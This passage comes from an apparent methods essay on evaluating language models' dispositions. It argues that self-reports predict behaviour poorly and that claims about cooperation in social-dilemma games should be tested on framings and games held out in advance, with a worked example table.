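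Broader studies also suggest that self-reports are a poor guide to behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too often. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of the models' behaviour. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with less of the corresponding behaviour in concrete scenarios. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found weak or no links between self-reported traits and either risk-taking or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

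Saponara and colleagues tried a measure closer to sharing, in which models chose repeatedly among nine ways of dividing points with another participant. These choices didn't predict how the models played the centipede game, and reversing the order of the nine options changed the results. GPT-5.4's answers went from self-interested to prosocial when it had to predict a person's choice instead of making its own.

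More specific questions may work better. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models' detailed self-reports predicted their behaviour about as well as people's intentions predict theirs when the questions and the task were in the same session. In separate sessions, the link disappeared for sycophancy but remained for a measure of honesty. An experimenter should therefore ask in a separate conversation, as with forecasts.

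The experimenter should also ask the model about each frame separately. An accurate self-report from model A would give a cooperation rate of about 90% in the community project and 20% in the business deal. "Fairly cooperative" would describe its average but none of its four rates.

### Predicting frames held out

All of these answers can be tested the same way. A researcher describes the model using only some of the frames, then writes down what it should do under the others before running them. A claim about a model's disposition has to pass this test, because otherwise it only summarizes past results.

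Here is the test applied to model A, leaving out one frame at a time. One method predicts the missing rate from the average of the other three. The other pairs community with ethical and business with game, and predicts each rate from the other member of its pair:

| Frame left out | Actual rate | Predicted from average | Predicted from pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| Business | 20% | 63% | 30% |
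| Ethical | 70% | 47% | 90% |
| Game | 30% | 60% | 20% |

The average is wrong by 37 points on average and the pairs by 15. This looks like a success for profiles, but it was easy to choose the pairs after seeing the rates. The researcher has to fix the rule first and then try it on new frames. For model B the average predicts every rate perfectly, so a single number is enough to describe it. (The researcher still has to check that the model isn't ignoring the payoffs.)

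A prediction should also be more accurate than assuming the model will do what the average model does under the new frame. If nearly all models cooperate with friends, correctly predicting that this one will too reveals little about it in particular.

The difficulty of a test for a classifier depends on what the researcher leaves out of its training data. Leaving out some runs of a prompt tests only whether the model gives similar answers to the same prompt. Leaving out whole stories makes the test harder, and leaving out a whole topic, such as every story about sport, makes it harder still. Given one story in which a model cooperated and one in which it defected, Robinson and Burden's simpler classifier would correctly identify the one in which it cooperated 78% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that the models' choices follow patterns, but predicting choices on a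 topic the classifier had never seen would be a more demanding test of whether those patterns extend to new settings.

A rule can also work well over a wide range and fail outside it. In the payoff-scaling study, describing Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as cooperative instead of selfish raised its cooperation by 22 points on average across the eight larger payoff scales. At the two smallest scales, where no payoff was above 1, the same description lowered its cooperation by 46 points. Testing only the larger scales would have given good evidence for a rule that was badly wrong at the smaller ones. The frames left out should therefore differ from the others in the ways that future uses are likely to differ.

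A new version of a model needs a new test. In the version of the centipede game that could end in an equal split, GPT-5.1 never ended the game early. GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always ended it from the third turn on.

A claim about sharing in general has to predict a model's behavior in new games as well as new frames. Affonso found that models with high cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less for themselves when bargaining. A profile that predicts behavior in new versions of the prisoner's dilemma may therefore fail when the task is to divide a sum of money.
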